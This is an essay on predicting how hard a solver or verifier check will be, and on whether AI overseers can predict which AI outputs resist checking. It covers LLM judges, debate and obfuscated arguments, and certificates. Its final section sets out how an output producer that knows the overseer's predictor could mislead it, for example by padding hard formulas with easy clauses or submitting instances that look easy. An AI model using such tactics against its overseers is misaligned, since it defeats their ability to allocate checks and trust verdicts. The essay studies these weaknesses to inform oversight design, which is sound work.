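In *Predicting SMT Solver Performance for Software Verification*, Healy, Monahan and Power (2017) built a solver selector called Where4 for Why3, a platform that can send the same proof goal to many solvers. They ran eight solvers for up to ten seconds on each of the 1,048 goals produced by the 128 example programs that come with Why3. For every solver, 99 percent of the useful answers it gave within a minute arrived in under ten seconds.

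The best single solver, Alt-Ergo 1.01, proved 60 percent of the goals, and the eight solvers between them proved 80 percent. The figures for whole programs were much lower, because a single unproved goal leaves a program unverified. Alt-Ergo verified 27 percent of the programs, and choosing the best solver for each program would have raised this to 38 percent.

Where4's features are counts of the syntactic elements in a goal. Where4 first runs Alt-Ergo for one second. If that fails, a random forest predicts a score for each solver, equal to its runtime plus a penalty of ten seconds for "unknown" or twenty for a timeout or an error. Where4 then runs the solvers in order, lowest predicted score first, until one settles the goal. For the final test, Healy and colleagues used goals from 32 programs that they had kept entirely out of training. This is stricter than the random split that Hutter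 and colleagues used for SAT.

Where4 proved 203 of the 263 test goals, against 177 for Alt-Ergo alone. The increase comes from having eight solvers, because trying them in any order would eventually prove the same 203 goals. What prediction saves is time:

| Order in which the solvers run | Average time per proved goal |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.37 s |
| Where4 | 1.98 s |
| Random | 5.70 s |
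| Worst possible | 18.35 s |

The forest predicted costs poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.28 in cross-validation. A variant trained on discretised costs had an $R^2$ of −0.18, which is worse than always predicting the average, but its orderings were slightly faster.

*Algorithm Selection for SMT* (Scott, Niemetz and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to the whole standard SMT language. Its tool, MachSMT, fits a separate hardness model for each solver and each combination of theories. Most of its 196 features count how often a construct of the language occurs. The others include the nesting depth of quantifiers and the file size in bytes.

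They tested MachSMT by cross-validation on data from the 2019 and 2020 SMT competitions, where it beat the best single solver in 57 of 119 divisions. The score is the total runtime, with a penalty of twice the cutoff for each unsolved formula. These are four of the 2020 divisions, for which the cutoff was 1,200 seconds:

| Subject of the formulas | Formulas | Single best solver | MachSMT | Virtual best solver |
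|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-vectors, floating-point and real numbers | 153 | 31,111 | 175 | 160 |
| Bit-vectors | 6,861 | 431,768 | 400,074 | 244,155 |
| Functions and integers, with quantifiers | 2,278 | 2,363,828 | 2,439,074 | 2,139,934 |
| Arrays, functions and integers | 467 | 18 | 2,413 | 9 |

MachSMT closed almost the whole gap in the first division and 17 percent of the gap in the second. In the last division, its score was over 100 times the best solver's. The difference is about one timeout penalty, so a single bad choice among 467 probably explains it.

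Counting the constructs in a formula can miss what makes it easy to solve. One family of small bit-vector formulas is trivial for any solver with the right simplification rules. MachSMT selected the solver Bitwuzla for them because it is usually fastest on small files, but Bitwuzla lacks some of those rules. Adding features that describe the original problem can help. On formulas from firewalls and routers, MachSMT improved on the best solver's score by 42.5 percent with its standard features and by 77.3 percent with added features such as the number of firewall rules.

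Scott and colleagues call the accuracy of the runtime predictions "quite poor", although the solver rankings can be very accurate. So for SMT, these two studies give much better support for choosing a solver than for predicting how long a proof will take.

### Neural networks

Neural-network verifiers usually check that a classifier gives the same answer for every input close to a given one. A counterexample is a nearby input, such as a slightly altered image, that the network labels differently. Many verifiers split the problem into cases, compute bounds on the network's output in each, and split a case further if its bounds are inconclusive. The number of cases can grow exponentially, as it can in a SAT solver's search tree.

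The size of the permitted change strongly affects verification time. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for changes to a limited number of pixels, with a cutoff of 30 minutes for most networks. The verifier succeeded on 99.8 percent of instances when three pixels could change, 98.8 percent for four and 86.6 percent for five. A 28-by-28 image has 80 million possible sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. The pixel limit is therefore an informative feature that is easy to obtain, but it cannot identify which five-pixel instances will fail.

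*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) includes results for the verifier Marabou with two rules for choosing the next split. For each network that classifies handwritten digits, there were 500 instances and a cutoff of 30 minutes:

| Layers of 256 neurons | Solved with BaBSR | Average time | Solved with pseudo-impact | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 370 | 28.3 s | 405 | 77.9 s |
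| 4 | 281 | 30.1 s | 298 | 72.5 s |
| 6 | 248 | 86.1 s | 240 | 42.5 s |

The times are averages over solved instances. Deeper networks were harder for both rules. Pseudo-impact solved more instances on the two smaller networks, and BaBSR solved more on the largest. A selector might therefore gain something by choosing between the two rules.

The averages also suggest that a run still going after ten times the average solving time will probably not finish before the cutoff. With four layers and BaBSR, at most a tenth of the 281 solved runs can have taken more than ten times the average, or 301 seconds. If the 219 unsolved runs all reached the cutoff, then at least 88 percent of the runs still going at 301 seconds did not finish in time. Neither study builds a model that predicts runtime from features, and a useful one would have to do better than this rule, which uses only elapsed time.

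### Changes that should not affect the proof

The main evidence against easy prediction comes from edits that leave a formula's meaning intact. Developers had long complained that renaming a variable could make a finished proof fail. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured how often this happens. They collected 17,043 SMT queries from six verified systems, including a security hypervisor and a key-value store, and made variants of each query in three ways:

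- They shuffled the order of the assertions.
- They renamed the symbols consistently.
- They left the text alone and changed the solver's random seed.

They made 60 variants of each query by each method and ran the solver Z3 on each variant for up to 60 seconds. A run succeeds if Z3 proves the query unsatisfiable. A query is stable if at least 95 percent of its variants succeed, unsolvable if fewer than 5 percent do, and unstable in between. If the methods put a query in different categories, it counts as unstable. Sixty variants are enough for the clear cases, because a query with a true success rate of 95 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding on all 60.

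Some queries might look unstable only because their normal runtime is close to the cutoff. Zhou and colleagues therefore did not label a query unstable if its successful runs averaged 48 seconds or more. Allowing up to 150 seconds per run left the share of unstable queries about the same.

With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6 percent of the queries were unstable. The share was 5.0 percent for the hypervisor Komodo, written in Dafny (a language with a built-in verifier), but only 0.5 percent for a partial reimplementation in a more restricted logic. In Komodo, 37 percent of the unstable queries were detected only by shuffling, 7 percent only by renaming and 4 percent only by using a new seed.

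Changes to the solver can also make queries unstable. Between two versions of Z3 released in 2019 and 2020, 285 stable queries became unstable. Zhou and colleagues traced two thirds of these to two small code changes that affected how Z3 orders the parts of an "or" statement. A hardness model trained on the older version would have had no data on the effects of these changes.

Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, extended the measurements to two other uses of SMT solvers, bounded model checking and symbolic execution, and to competition queries. They ran Z3 and another leading solver, cvc5, on 60,000 shuffled queries with a 20-minute cutoff. Depending on the source and solver, 0 to 9 percent of randomly chosen queries were unstable. Among hard queries, which had timed out for at least one solver, the share was 1 to 29 percent.

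Choosing hard queries by their timeouts probably inflates the second range, since a query that sometimes times out is more likely to be sampled than one that always finishes. But even among queries that every variant finished, Evans and colleagues found that those with longer average runtimes had larger standard deviations relative to the average.

### What order-blind features cannot predict

Shuffling a query's assertions or renaming its symbols does not change Where4's counts. Shuffling does not change MachSMT's features either, and renaming can change only one of them, the file size. Graph neural networks usually ignore order and names. All these models therefore give essentially the same prediction for two variants of a query, even if one succeeds in a second and the other times out. If half of a query's variants succeed, any yes-or-no prediction from such features is wrong for half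 of them.

Unstable queries have little effect on overall accuracy. If 2.6 percent of queries are unstable and the best possible forecast is wrong for at most half of their variants, they add at most 1.3 percentage points to its error rate. But most queries in a finished project verify without trouble, so unstable queries may make up a large part of the cases where a forecast would be useful.

A model can still predict the probability of success. For a query with a success rate of one half, the right forecast is 50 percent, even though this doesn't predict whether the solver will succeed on a particular version of the query. Probing features might predict that better, because they come from running the solver on the version's actual text. Shuffling a query can also serve as a kind of restart.

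### Attempts to make solvers stable

If a program could convert every variant of a query to the same text, the solver would treat them all alike. Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization*, proved that a perfect method exists but is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Their fast approximation has three steps:

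1. Sort the assertions by their structure, ignoring the names that users chose.
2. Rename the symbols in order of appearance.
3. Sort the assertions again, using the new names.

They made ten variants of each of about 57,700 queries and compared the total penalised runtime of each group of queries across the ten variants. Normalisation reduced the variation in every group. However, in four of the six Mariposa projects, the ten variants of a query still had ten different texts after normalisation.

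*Cazamariposas* reports a less favourable result for the same method. The number of unstable queries fell by 20 percent on one Mariposa project but rose by 76 percent on another and by 4 percent overall. A project's total runtime can stay steady while individual queries switch between success and failure, so the two measures can disagree.

Removing axioms that have little to do with the claim worked better. According to *Cazamariposas*, an earlier tool called SHAKE reduced instability on the Mariposa queries by 29 percent for Z3 and 41 percent for cvc5.

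Cazamariposas is a tool for repairing individual queries. It compares a variant of the query that succeeds with one that fails, looks for axioms that the solver applied too often or too rarely in the failing run, edits one or two of them, and tests whether the new query is stable. It repaired 70 percent of 615 unstable queries from 12 projects, and 87 percent of the repairs involved a single axiom. In one case the cause was a function that the proof did not need, from an unrelated part of the code. A feature that counts a query's axioms would hardly reflect the effect of one axiom among thousands.

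Cebeci and colleagues conjecture that most of the instability in today's verifiers comes from fixable engineering problems. They examined 11 unstable queries by hand and traced six to solver bugs, two to unsuitable settings and three to misunderstandings of how the solver applies axioms. For three of the queries, every variant had timed out after 60 seconds, but Z3 solved each in less than a second once they fixed the bugs. They did not choose the queries systematically, and each took several days of work, so the conjecture remains open. If it is right, fixing these problems will make solvers more predictable.

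### AI-written code and proofs

An AI system can write a program in Dafny or in Verus, a verifier for Rust, along with the hints the solver needs. The verifier checks it the same way it checks human-written code. None of the studies above reports how often AI-written code verifies, how often its checks time out, or whether one could predict either from the program's text.

Instability rates from human-written projects may not apply to AI-written code, because they depend heavily on how people write the code. In the Mariposa study, only 4 of 1,755 queries from vWasm, a verified compiler, were unstable. Its developers had done a great deal of manual work to make the proofs stable, for example by limiting their use of quantifiers. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports that between 0 and 1.4 percent of queries were unstable in versions of two Verus projects, IronKV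 and Splinter. Zhou and colleagues point out that they studied cleaned-up final versions, which probably understates how much instability developers meet during development. An AI system that submits successive drafts to a verifier is still at the development stage.

Drafts also contain false claims, which may be missing from such models' training data. Every query in the Mariposa study should be unsatisfiable, and no solver found any of Where4's 1,048 goals to be invalid. A model trained on such data has no examples of how a solver behaves on a wrong program. When the formula contains quantifiers, the solver often cannot confirm a counterexample and returns "unknown" or times out, as it may on a true claim that is hard to prove.

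Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check, receives a complete proof and does not search for missing steps, so shuffling axioms cannot send it down a different search path. Its runtime depends on the proof's length and the calculations in it. But people and AI systems usually write Lean proofs as scripts that call search procedures to fill in the steps, and these can time out before the kernel has anything to check.

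## Whether an overseer could predict which AI outputs resist checking

Program verification suits hardness models because most of the check is a solver run. Other AI outputs get other kinds of checks: developers review code changes, specialists read reports, and AI models grade the answers of other AI models. An overseer has a checking budget, meaning the time or money available for checking one output. The argument that a learned model could predict which outputs will defeat that budget has four premises:

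1. The check has a cost or an outcome that someone can measure.
2. Cheap features of the output carry information about it.
3. Future outputs resemble the ones used for training.
4. The predictor's mistakes are affordable.

### Unresolved and wrongly judged outputs

The first premise is most likely to hold when a program does the checking. A SAT solver without bugs either answers correctly or runs out of time. Its log records which happened and how long the run took, so every run provides a training example without extra work.

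A human or model judge can also give a wrong answer confidently and on time. Here, an output is "unresolved" if the check ends without a verdict and "wrongly judged" if the verdict is incorrect.

| | Unresolved | Wrongly judged |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A solver reaches its cutoff | A reviewer approves a flawed report |
| What the overseer sees | No verdict | A verdict, often a confident one |
| How to collect training data | Record the runtimes | Repeat the check with a more reliable method |

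*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how language models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The human examiners found serious legal errors in the written judgments, although those from the most advanced models, such as GPT-4.1, could seem professionally drafted to a non-expert. One examiner said such a judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When another language model graded the same work, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. Recording grading times would not have exposed the problem, because a grader who reads carelessly and misses the errors finishes sooner.

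In many of these errors, the judge accepts a wrong answer, which is more dangerous than rejecting a right one. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, found that roughly 60 to 65 percent of the three best judges' mistakes were of this kind.

To train a predictor of wrong verdicts, an overseer has to audit a sample of outputs with a better method, such as a panel of experts. If 3 percent of verdicts are wrong, 10,000 audits yield only about 300 wrong ones to learn from. Test problems with known answers take less work to gather, but they may not resemble the work the overseer has to check.

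### Forecasting the review of code changes

The most direct evidence on the second premise comes from code review. Developers, and now AI agents, submit changes as pull requests, which a project's maintainers review before merging. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 33,707 pull requests written by AI agents. They tried to predict which would be in the fifth with the most reviews and comments, using only features available at submission, such as the number of lines changed and the types of files.

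The model's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen costly change higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model was trained on earlier pull requests and had an AUC of 0.96 on later ones. Reviewing the fifth of changes with the highest scores would have covered 69 percent of the costly ones. A model that read the descriptions of the changes had an AUC of only 0.52 on projects absent from its training data.

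Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, using the same data collection, which also includes changes written by people. Their features accounted for 20 percent of the variance in the number of review comments and 12 percent of the variance in the time until a change was merged. They also predicted whether maintainers would accept a change, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.958, compared with 0.957 for always predicting "accepted".

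Dao and colleagues only had to identify the fifth of changes that took the most effort to review, while Pansuriya and colleagues tried to predict the amounts. Time to merge also depends on how busy the reviewers are, which the features of a change don't show. An overseer who wants to predict checking effort should therefore record the hours someone spends checking an output rather than the days it waits in a queue.

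Neither study measures whether the reviewers were right. If a maintainer merges a change within a minute, it counts as requiring little effort to review, even if it has a hidden security flaw, and 28 percent of the agents' pull requests were merged almost at once. Dao and colleagues also looked at changes that took a lot of effort to review but that their model missed. Many were small and looked safe, but stalled because the agent could not handle subjective feedback.

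### Assessor models

Predicting whether an AI system will answer correctly is a related problem with a larger literature. An assessor is a model that predicts another system's score on each instance. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) connects this idea to algorithm selection. *PredictaBoard* (2025) defines an assessor as a function $a : \mathcal{I} \to [0,1]$ that maps each instance to the estimated probability that a language model's output will be valid, without seeing that output.

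Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, built assessors in much the same way as Hutter and colleagues built hardness models:

1. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. The ratings run from 0 to "5 or above". The rated collection is called ADeLe, for annotated demand levels.
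2. They recorded which questions each of 15 language models answered correctly.
3. For each language model, they trained a random forest to predict success from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of success and the share of correct answers.

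| Test questions | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

An overseer could apply the same method to a judge instead of the answering model, and predict whether the judge's verdict will be correct. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect only partial success. The researchers had 15 language models solve problems with known answers and judge one another's solutions, and they defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. The judges were more likely to accept correct solutions on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong solutions showed no consistent relation to difficulty.

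Difficulty is still useful to the overseer, because harder problems have more wrong solutions to begin with. Let $w$ be the share of solutions that are wrong, $r$ the probability that the judge rejects a wrong one, and $c$ the probability that it accepts a correct one. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong is

$$\frac{w(1-r)}{w(1-r) + (1-w)c}.$$

Suppose the judge rejects 80 percent of wrong solutions on both easy and hard problems. If 5 percent of solutions to easy problems are wrong and the judge accepts 95 percent of the correct ones, about 1 percent of the accepted solutions are wrong. If half the solutions to hard problems are wrong and the judge accepts 70 percent of the correct ones, that share rises to about 22 percent. A forecast of difficulty therefore helps the overseer decide which groups of accepted outputs to audit, even if it can't predict which wrong solutions within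 a group will fool the judge.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Some arguments are hard to check even though nothing about them looks difficult. The main evidence comes from research on debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems defend opposing answers before a human judge. The debaters break a disputed claim into smaller claims, pick one, and repeat the process until they reach a claim the judge can check.

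Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors. A version of the dishonest argument that RSA-2048 is prime splits the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, at some value $X$:

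1. There is no factor below $X$.
2. There is no factor from $X$ upwards.

Exactly one of these claims is false. Anyone who could always identify it could find the smaller factor by repeated halving in about a thousand steps, so locating the error is as hard as factoring the number.

The argument is two lines long, so a predictor that relied on length would class it as easy. A mathematician would recognise the difficulty, and Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice. They were more concerned about the physics problems, where they found no reliable difference between obfuscated arguments and honest ones. Both were long, and a single error in either could invalidate its conclusion. If one of 10,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it.

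A hardness model might learn to predict that such arguments are hard to check. It would then flag the honest ones along with the obfuscated ones, and the flag would not indicate which conclusions are true.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the second debater no longer has to locate the flaw. In simplified form, each round works as follows:

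1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The next round concerns that subclaim. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward grows with the size of the error. Suppose one of 100 subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 99 percent chance of being true. The prover will almost certainly pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only one percentage point, so it gains very little.

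Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator with not much more computing power than the prover can, on average, prevent a dishonest prover from profiting in this way. But an honest prover can win only if its argument is stable. If each subclaim's assumed truth value is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where a small $\rho$ means a stable argument. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem incorrect, and a revision dated July 2026 corrects the error.

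For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be mistaken before the majority disappeared, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are. By contrast, an argument that needs all $q$ of its subclaims to be true fails if any one of them is false, so $\rho = q$.

Long proofs are of the second kind. A proof with $T$ steps splits into two halves that must both be correct, then into quarters, and so on for $d = \log_2 T$ rounds, with $\rho = 2$ each time. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, here $1/(2T)$. The estimator has to be accurate on that scale. The computation the theorem allows it grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, so roughly with $T^2$, which is more than checking all $T$ steps would take.

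The protocol is therefore most useful for conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence. It removes the prover's incentive to use obfuscated arguments, but it does not predict which arguments are obfuscated. It also rejects true arguments when the prover has no stable version of them.

### New tasks and stronger producers

As with the guarantees from learning theory, a predictor's measured accuracy applies to outputs like those in its training data. Some evidence for the third premise comes from code review. Dao and colleagues' model had an AUC of about 0.83 on projects outside its training data, and above 0.95 on pull requests from an AI agent left out of training. The AUC of a predictor that used only the size of the change fell from 0.93 to 0.65 on new projects.

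The assessors became less accurate as the test questions became less familiar. According to the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), the AUC on new benchmarks fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. This is probably because 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands uncovered, and because few questions were too hard for the best models. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so an assessor for a late-2026 model would need new training data and much harder questions.

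As the producer (the AI system that submits the outputs) improves, the kind of errors it makes also changes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that judges had more trouble detecting the errors of stronger models. In the hard-problem example above, suppose a new producer halves the share of wrong solutions, from 50 to 25 percent. If the judge still rejects 80 percent of wrong solutions, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong falls from 22 to 9 percent. If it rejects only 60 percent, the share falls to 16 percent. A predictor fitted to the old producer's errors would miss this difference until someone audited the new producer's work. A separate problem is that a producer with information about how the predictor works might change its outputs in response.

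### The cost of the predictor's mistakes

Suppose an overseer receives 10,000 outputs, of which 3 percent would exceed the checking budget. A predictor flags 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

| | Exceed the budget | Within the budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 485 | 725 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,215 | 9,275 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 33 percent of the 725 flagged outputs are hard, because easy outputs far outnumber hard ones, so many get flagged by mistake. The predictor is still informative, since just 0.6 percent of the outputs it doesn't flag are hard.

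When hard outputs are rarer, a larger share of the flags are false. If only 0.3 percent of outputs exceeded the budget, the same predictor would flag about 523, of which 24 would be hard. Dao and colleagues' results for changes of fewer than 51 lines show the same effect. Their model had an AUC of 0.96 on these changes, but high-effort changes were so rare that they made up only 3.5 percent of the highest-scoring fifth.

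The 60 missed outputs have very different consequences for the two kinds of failure. Suppose the check is a solver run with a one-hour limit. The overseer discovers each miss when the hour is up, so the misses waste 60 hours, compared with 300 without a predictor. The overseer can tolerate these mistakes, but the predictor saves at most 240 hours in a workload that could run to thousands.

If the hard outputs are instead ones that the judge gets wrong, nothing reveals them after an hour. The overseer unknowingly acts on 60 incorrect verdicts, some of which may approve something harmful. A predictor would be most valuable for this kind of failure, but its misses also do the most harm here, and its training data are the hardest to collect. Sixty misses might be acceptable for restaurant recommendations, but probably not for changes to a hospital's drug-dosing software.

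### Spending more or rejecting

An overseer could respond to a flag by allowing more time to check that output. With a solver, false alarms would then add almost no time, because the 485 easy outputs finish within the normal time limit anyway. The 240 hard ones could each use up whatever extra time they get. If their runtimes have a heavy tail, many would still be unfinished after ten times the normal limit. For an unstable SMT query, several short runs on shuffled versions may be a better use of the time.

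When the checker is a judge, more checking usually means getting more opinions. If three judges are each wrong 20 percent of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 10 percent of the time when they err independently, but still 20 percent of the time when they always err together. Asking the same model again is closer to the second case, so *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats repeated verdicts as correlated.

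*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks. The errors depended more on the judge than on the difficulty of the criterion. This is encouraging for panels of judges, but it also means a predictor of errors has to be trained for a particular judge, just as a hardness model is trained for a particular solver.

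*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found much more agreement on errors that one judge had made with high confidence. Three language models judged 84 such cases, and 218 of their 252 verdicts repeated the error, compared with about 121 expected. This may be because the wording of the criterion clearly pointed to an answer that differed from the reference label, in which case some of the labels may be wrong. Either way, checking with a second model would rarely have flagged these cases.

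A larger judge does not always help either. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o was no more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B for filtering solutions from strong models or solutions to the easiest and hardest problems.

Another response is to reject every flagged output. In the example, the overseer would lose 485 checkable outputs to avoid 240 hard ones, which is worthwhile only if avoiding a hard output is worth more than twice as much as keeping a checkable one. The losses would also fall unevenly. Dao and colleagues warn that a filter based on size may penalise large code restructurings that a project needs. In mathematics, rejecting whatever is hard to check could eliminate the most important results.

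### Asking for a certificate

The overseer can instead ask the producer for a certificate, which moves most of the work to the party that already knows how it reached the answer. A satisfying assignment that took a solver a week to find can fit in a few kilobytes. Suppose the producer can supply valid certificates for 80 percent of the 485 false alarms and half of the 240 hard outputs. That leaves 217 of the 725 flagged outputs for the overseer to handle in other ways.

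Not every claim has a usable certificate. Some certificates are enormous, like the proof about Pythagorean triples, and no known format would let a program confirm that a legal judgment is sound. In mathematics, AI systems showed in 2026 that they can provide certificates even for very difficult results. On August 1, OpenAI released its Astra model's results on ten open problems, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that all ten came with proofs in Lean. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), researchers gave AI systems up to $300 for each of 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and had every solution formally verified.

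In September OpenAI followed with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that writing and verifying the Lean version took a further 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra. A reader commenting on the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) put the computing cost at one or two million dollars, which is at best a rough figure. Anyone can now rerun the check, and Quanta Magazine wrote that it gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

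Checking a proof written in ordinary language is less certain than checking one in Lean, which either accepts the proof or doesn't. In First Proof, another test of AI systems on research mathematics, experts reviewed the submissions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that they judged about five of the solutions from an internal OpenAI model to be correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent. Such verdicts can be wrong, and some of the people who read a proof carefully may disagree with the majority.

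Lean's acceptance shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the result is new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that researchers used AI to screen 700 Erdős problems listed as open and classed 13 as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature. A certificate also does not explain the result. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that the effect on mathematics will depend on experts understanding the solutions, and that this work has only begun.

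People also have to determine whether the formal statement says what they meant. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that an AI system first settled one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether that was the intended one. Participants in an online forum worked out which version Erdős must have meant, and one of them then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to that version. The extended argument became the accepted solution. Similarly, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem establishes statement C of the official prize problem, which allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Lean can confirm the theorem, but it can't determine whether a reader who heard that "Navier–Stokes is solved" had that statement in mind.

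Smaller mismatches are easier to overlook. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers include no negatives. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean, and a producer can prove it without proving the textbook's claim. To catch this, a reviewer has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. That is usually far less text than the proof, but the reviewer can still confidently misread it, and the mistake won't show up as a timeout.

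## How a producer that knows the predictor could mislead it

A producer that knows the predictor can break the assumption that new instances resemble the training data, either by choosing which instances to submit or by altering them first. It then resembles the program $q$ in the diagonal argument, which did the opposite of what was predicted.

The producer could submit a hard instance that looks easy, so that the overseer starts a check that will not finish within the checking budget. It could also submit an easy instance that looks hard, so that the overseer gives the output whatever treatment it reserves for hard instances. Both kinds exist because the features contain far less information than the instance they describe.

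### Different instances with the same features

Leyton-Brown and colleagues note that several instances with different runtimes can have the same feature values. There are about $10^{4454}$ ways to choose 1,000 different three-variable clauses over 200 variables. If each of SATzilla's 48 features can take a million values, there are only $10^{288}$ possible lists of feature values. Even if formulas that differ only in their variable names count as one, the average list describes at least $10^{3790}$ formulas, and a model gives all of them the same prediction.

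Factoring provides a pair of formulas that differ greatly in difficulty. To factor a number $N$, one can write a formula that describes a multiplication circuit. The circuit's inputs are the binary digits of two numbers greater than 1, and one single-variable clause per output digit sets the product to $N$. Two values of $N$ with the same number of binary digits give the same formula, except for which of the single-variable clauses are negated.

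The numbers $141 = 3 \times 47$ and $209 = 11 \times 19$ both have eight binary digits, four of which are 1. Their formulas have the same number of variables, clauses and negations, and their graphs are identical because the graphs ignore negation. Simplifying the formulas first may introduce small differences. Someone who tries the primes in order finds 3 on the second attempt and 11 on the fifth.

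Two 600-digit numbers can take very different amounts of time to factor. If one is 3 times a prime and the other is the product of two 300-digit primes, a solver that tries small factors first finishes the first almost at once, while the second would take any known method far too long. Static features, which are computed without running a solver, barely distinguish the two, so a model that uses only these features must be badly wrong about at least one. A producer can easily create either number, and it knows the factors because it chose the primes.

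A producer can hide a solution in a random formula in a similar way, by picking an assignment in advance and discarding every random clause that it violates. In the simplest version, seven of the eight ways to negate the variables in a three-variable clause survive, and 12 of their 21 literals agree with the hidden assignment. A variable therefore appears with its correct sign 57 percent of the time, and local search can follow this bias to the solution.

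Leyton-Brown and colleagues cite later methods that hide solutions better. In 2005 Achlioptas, Jia and Moore also discarded clauses that the opposite assignment violates. Across the six sign patterns that remain, exactly half the signs agree with the hidden assignment, so the bias disappears. In 2007 Jia, Moore and Strain chose clauses whose signs tend to disagree with the hidden assignment. At six clauses per variable, almost every ordinary random formula is unsatisfiable, so a classifier trained on those would probably label a formula with a hidden solution unsatisfiable too.

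A cruder trick is to pad a hard formula with easy clauses. A random formula at the satisfiability threshold with 600 variables has about 2,556 clauses, about half of them Horn clauses, and takes about a day to solve. If the producer adds 97,444 easy Horn clauses on other variables, the share of Horn clauses rises to almost 99 percent, which is typical of a very easy formula, but the solver still has to solve the original part.

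A producer can do the reverse just as simply by adding the four clauses "$y$ or $z$", "$y$ or not-$z$", "not-$y$ or $z$" and "not-$y$ or not-$z$" to the random formula. The formula is then unsatisfiable, and a solver that starts with $y$ proves this after one guess, but four extra clauses hardly change the features.

### Searching for hard instances

Leyton-Brown and colleagues used their own hardness models to make auctions harder. They wanted test instances on which a new algorithm could add the most to an existing portfolio, so they sampled auctions in proportion to the portfolio's predicted runtime:

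1. From a generator's settings alone, train a rough model of runtime, and use it to favour settings that tend to produce hard auctions.
2. Generate a large number of auctions with those settings.
3. Compute the full features of each auction and predict its runtime.
4. Pick an auction at random, with probability proportional to this prediction divided by the rough prediction from step 1. The division stops the settings from counting twice.

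They tried this on two standard generators that had produced only easy auctions, and got auctions 100 times harder than any they had seen from one generator and 50 times harder than any from the other. On average, the new auctions took longer to solve than the slowest of the old ones.

These auctions show that a producer can use the model to search quickly, screening thousands of candidates without running a solver. They don't show that anyone can mislead the model, because it correctly predicted that the auctions would be hard. To find hard instances that the model predicts are easy, the producer would have to keep candidates with short predicted runtimes and then run the solver on them to see which predictions are wrong.

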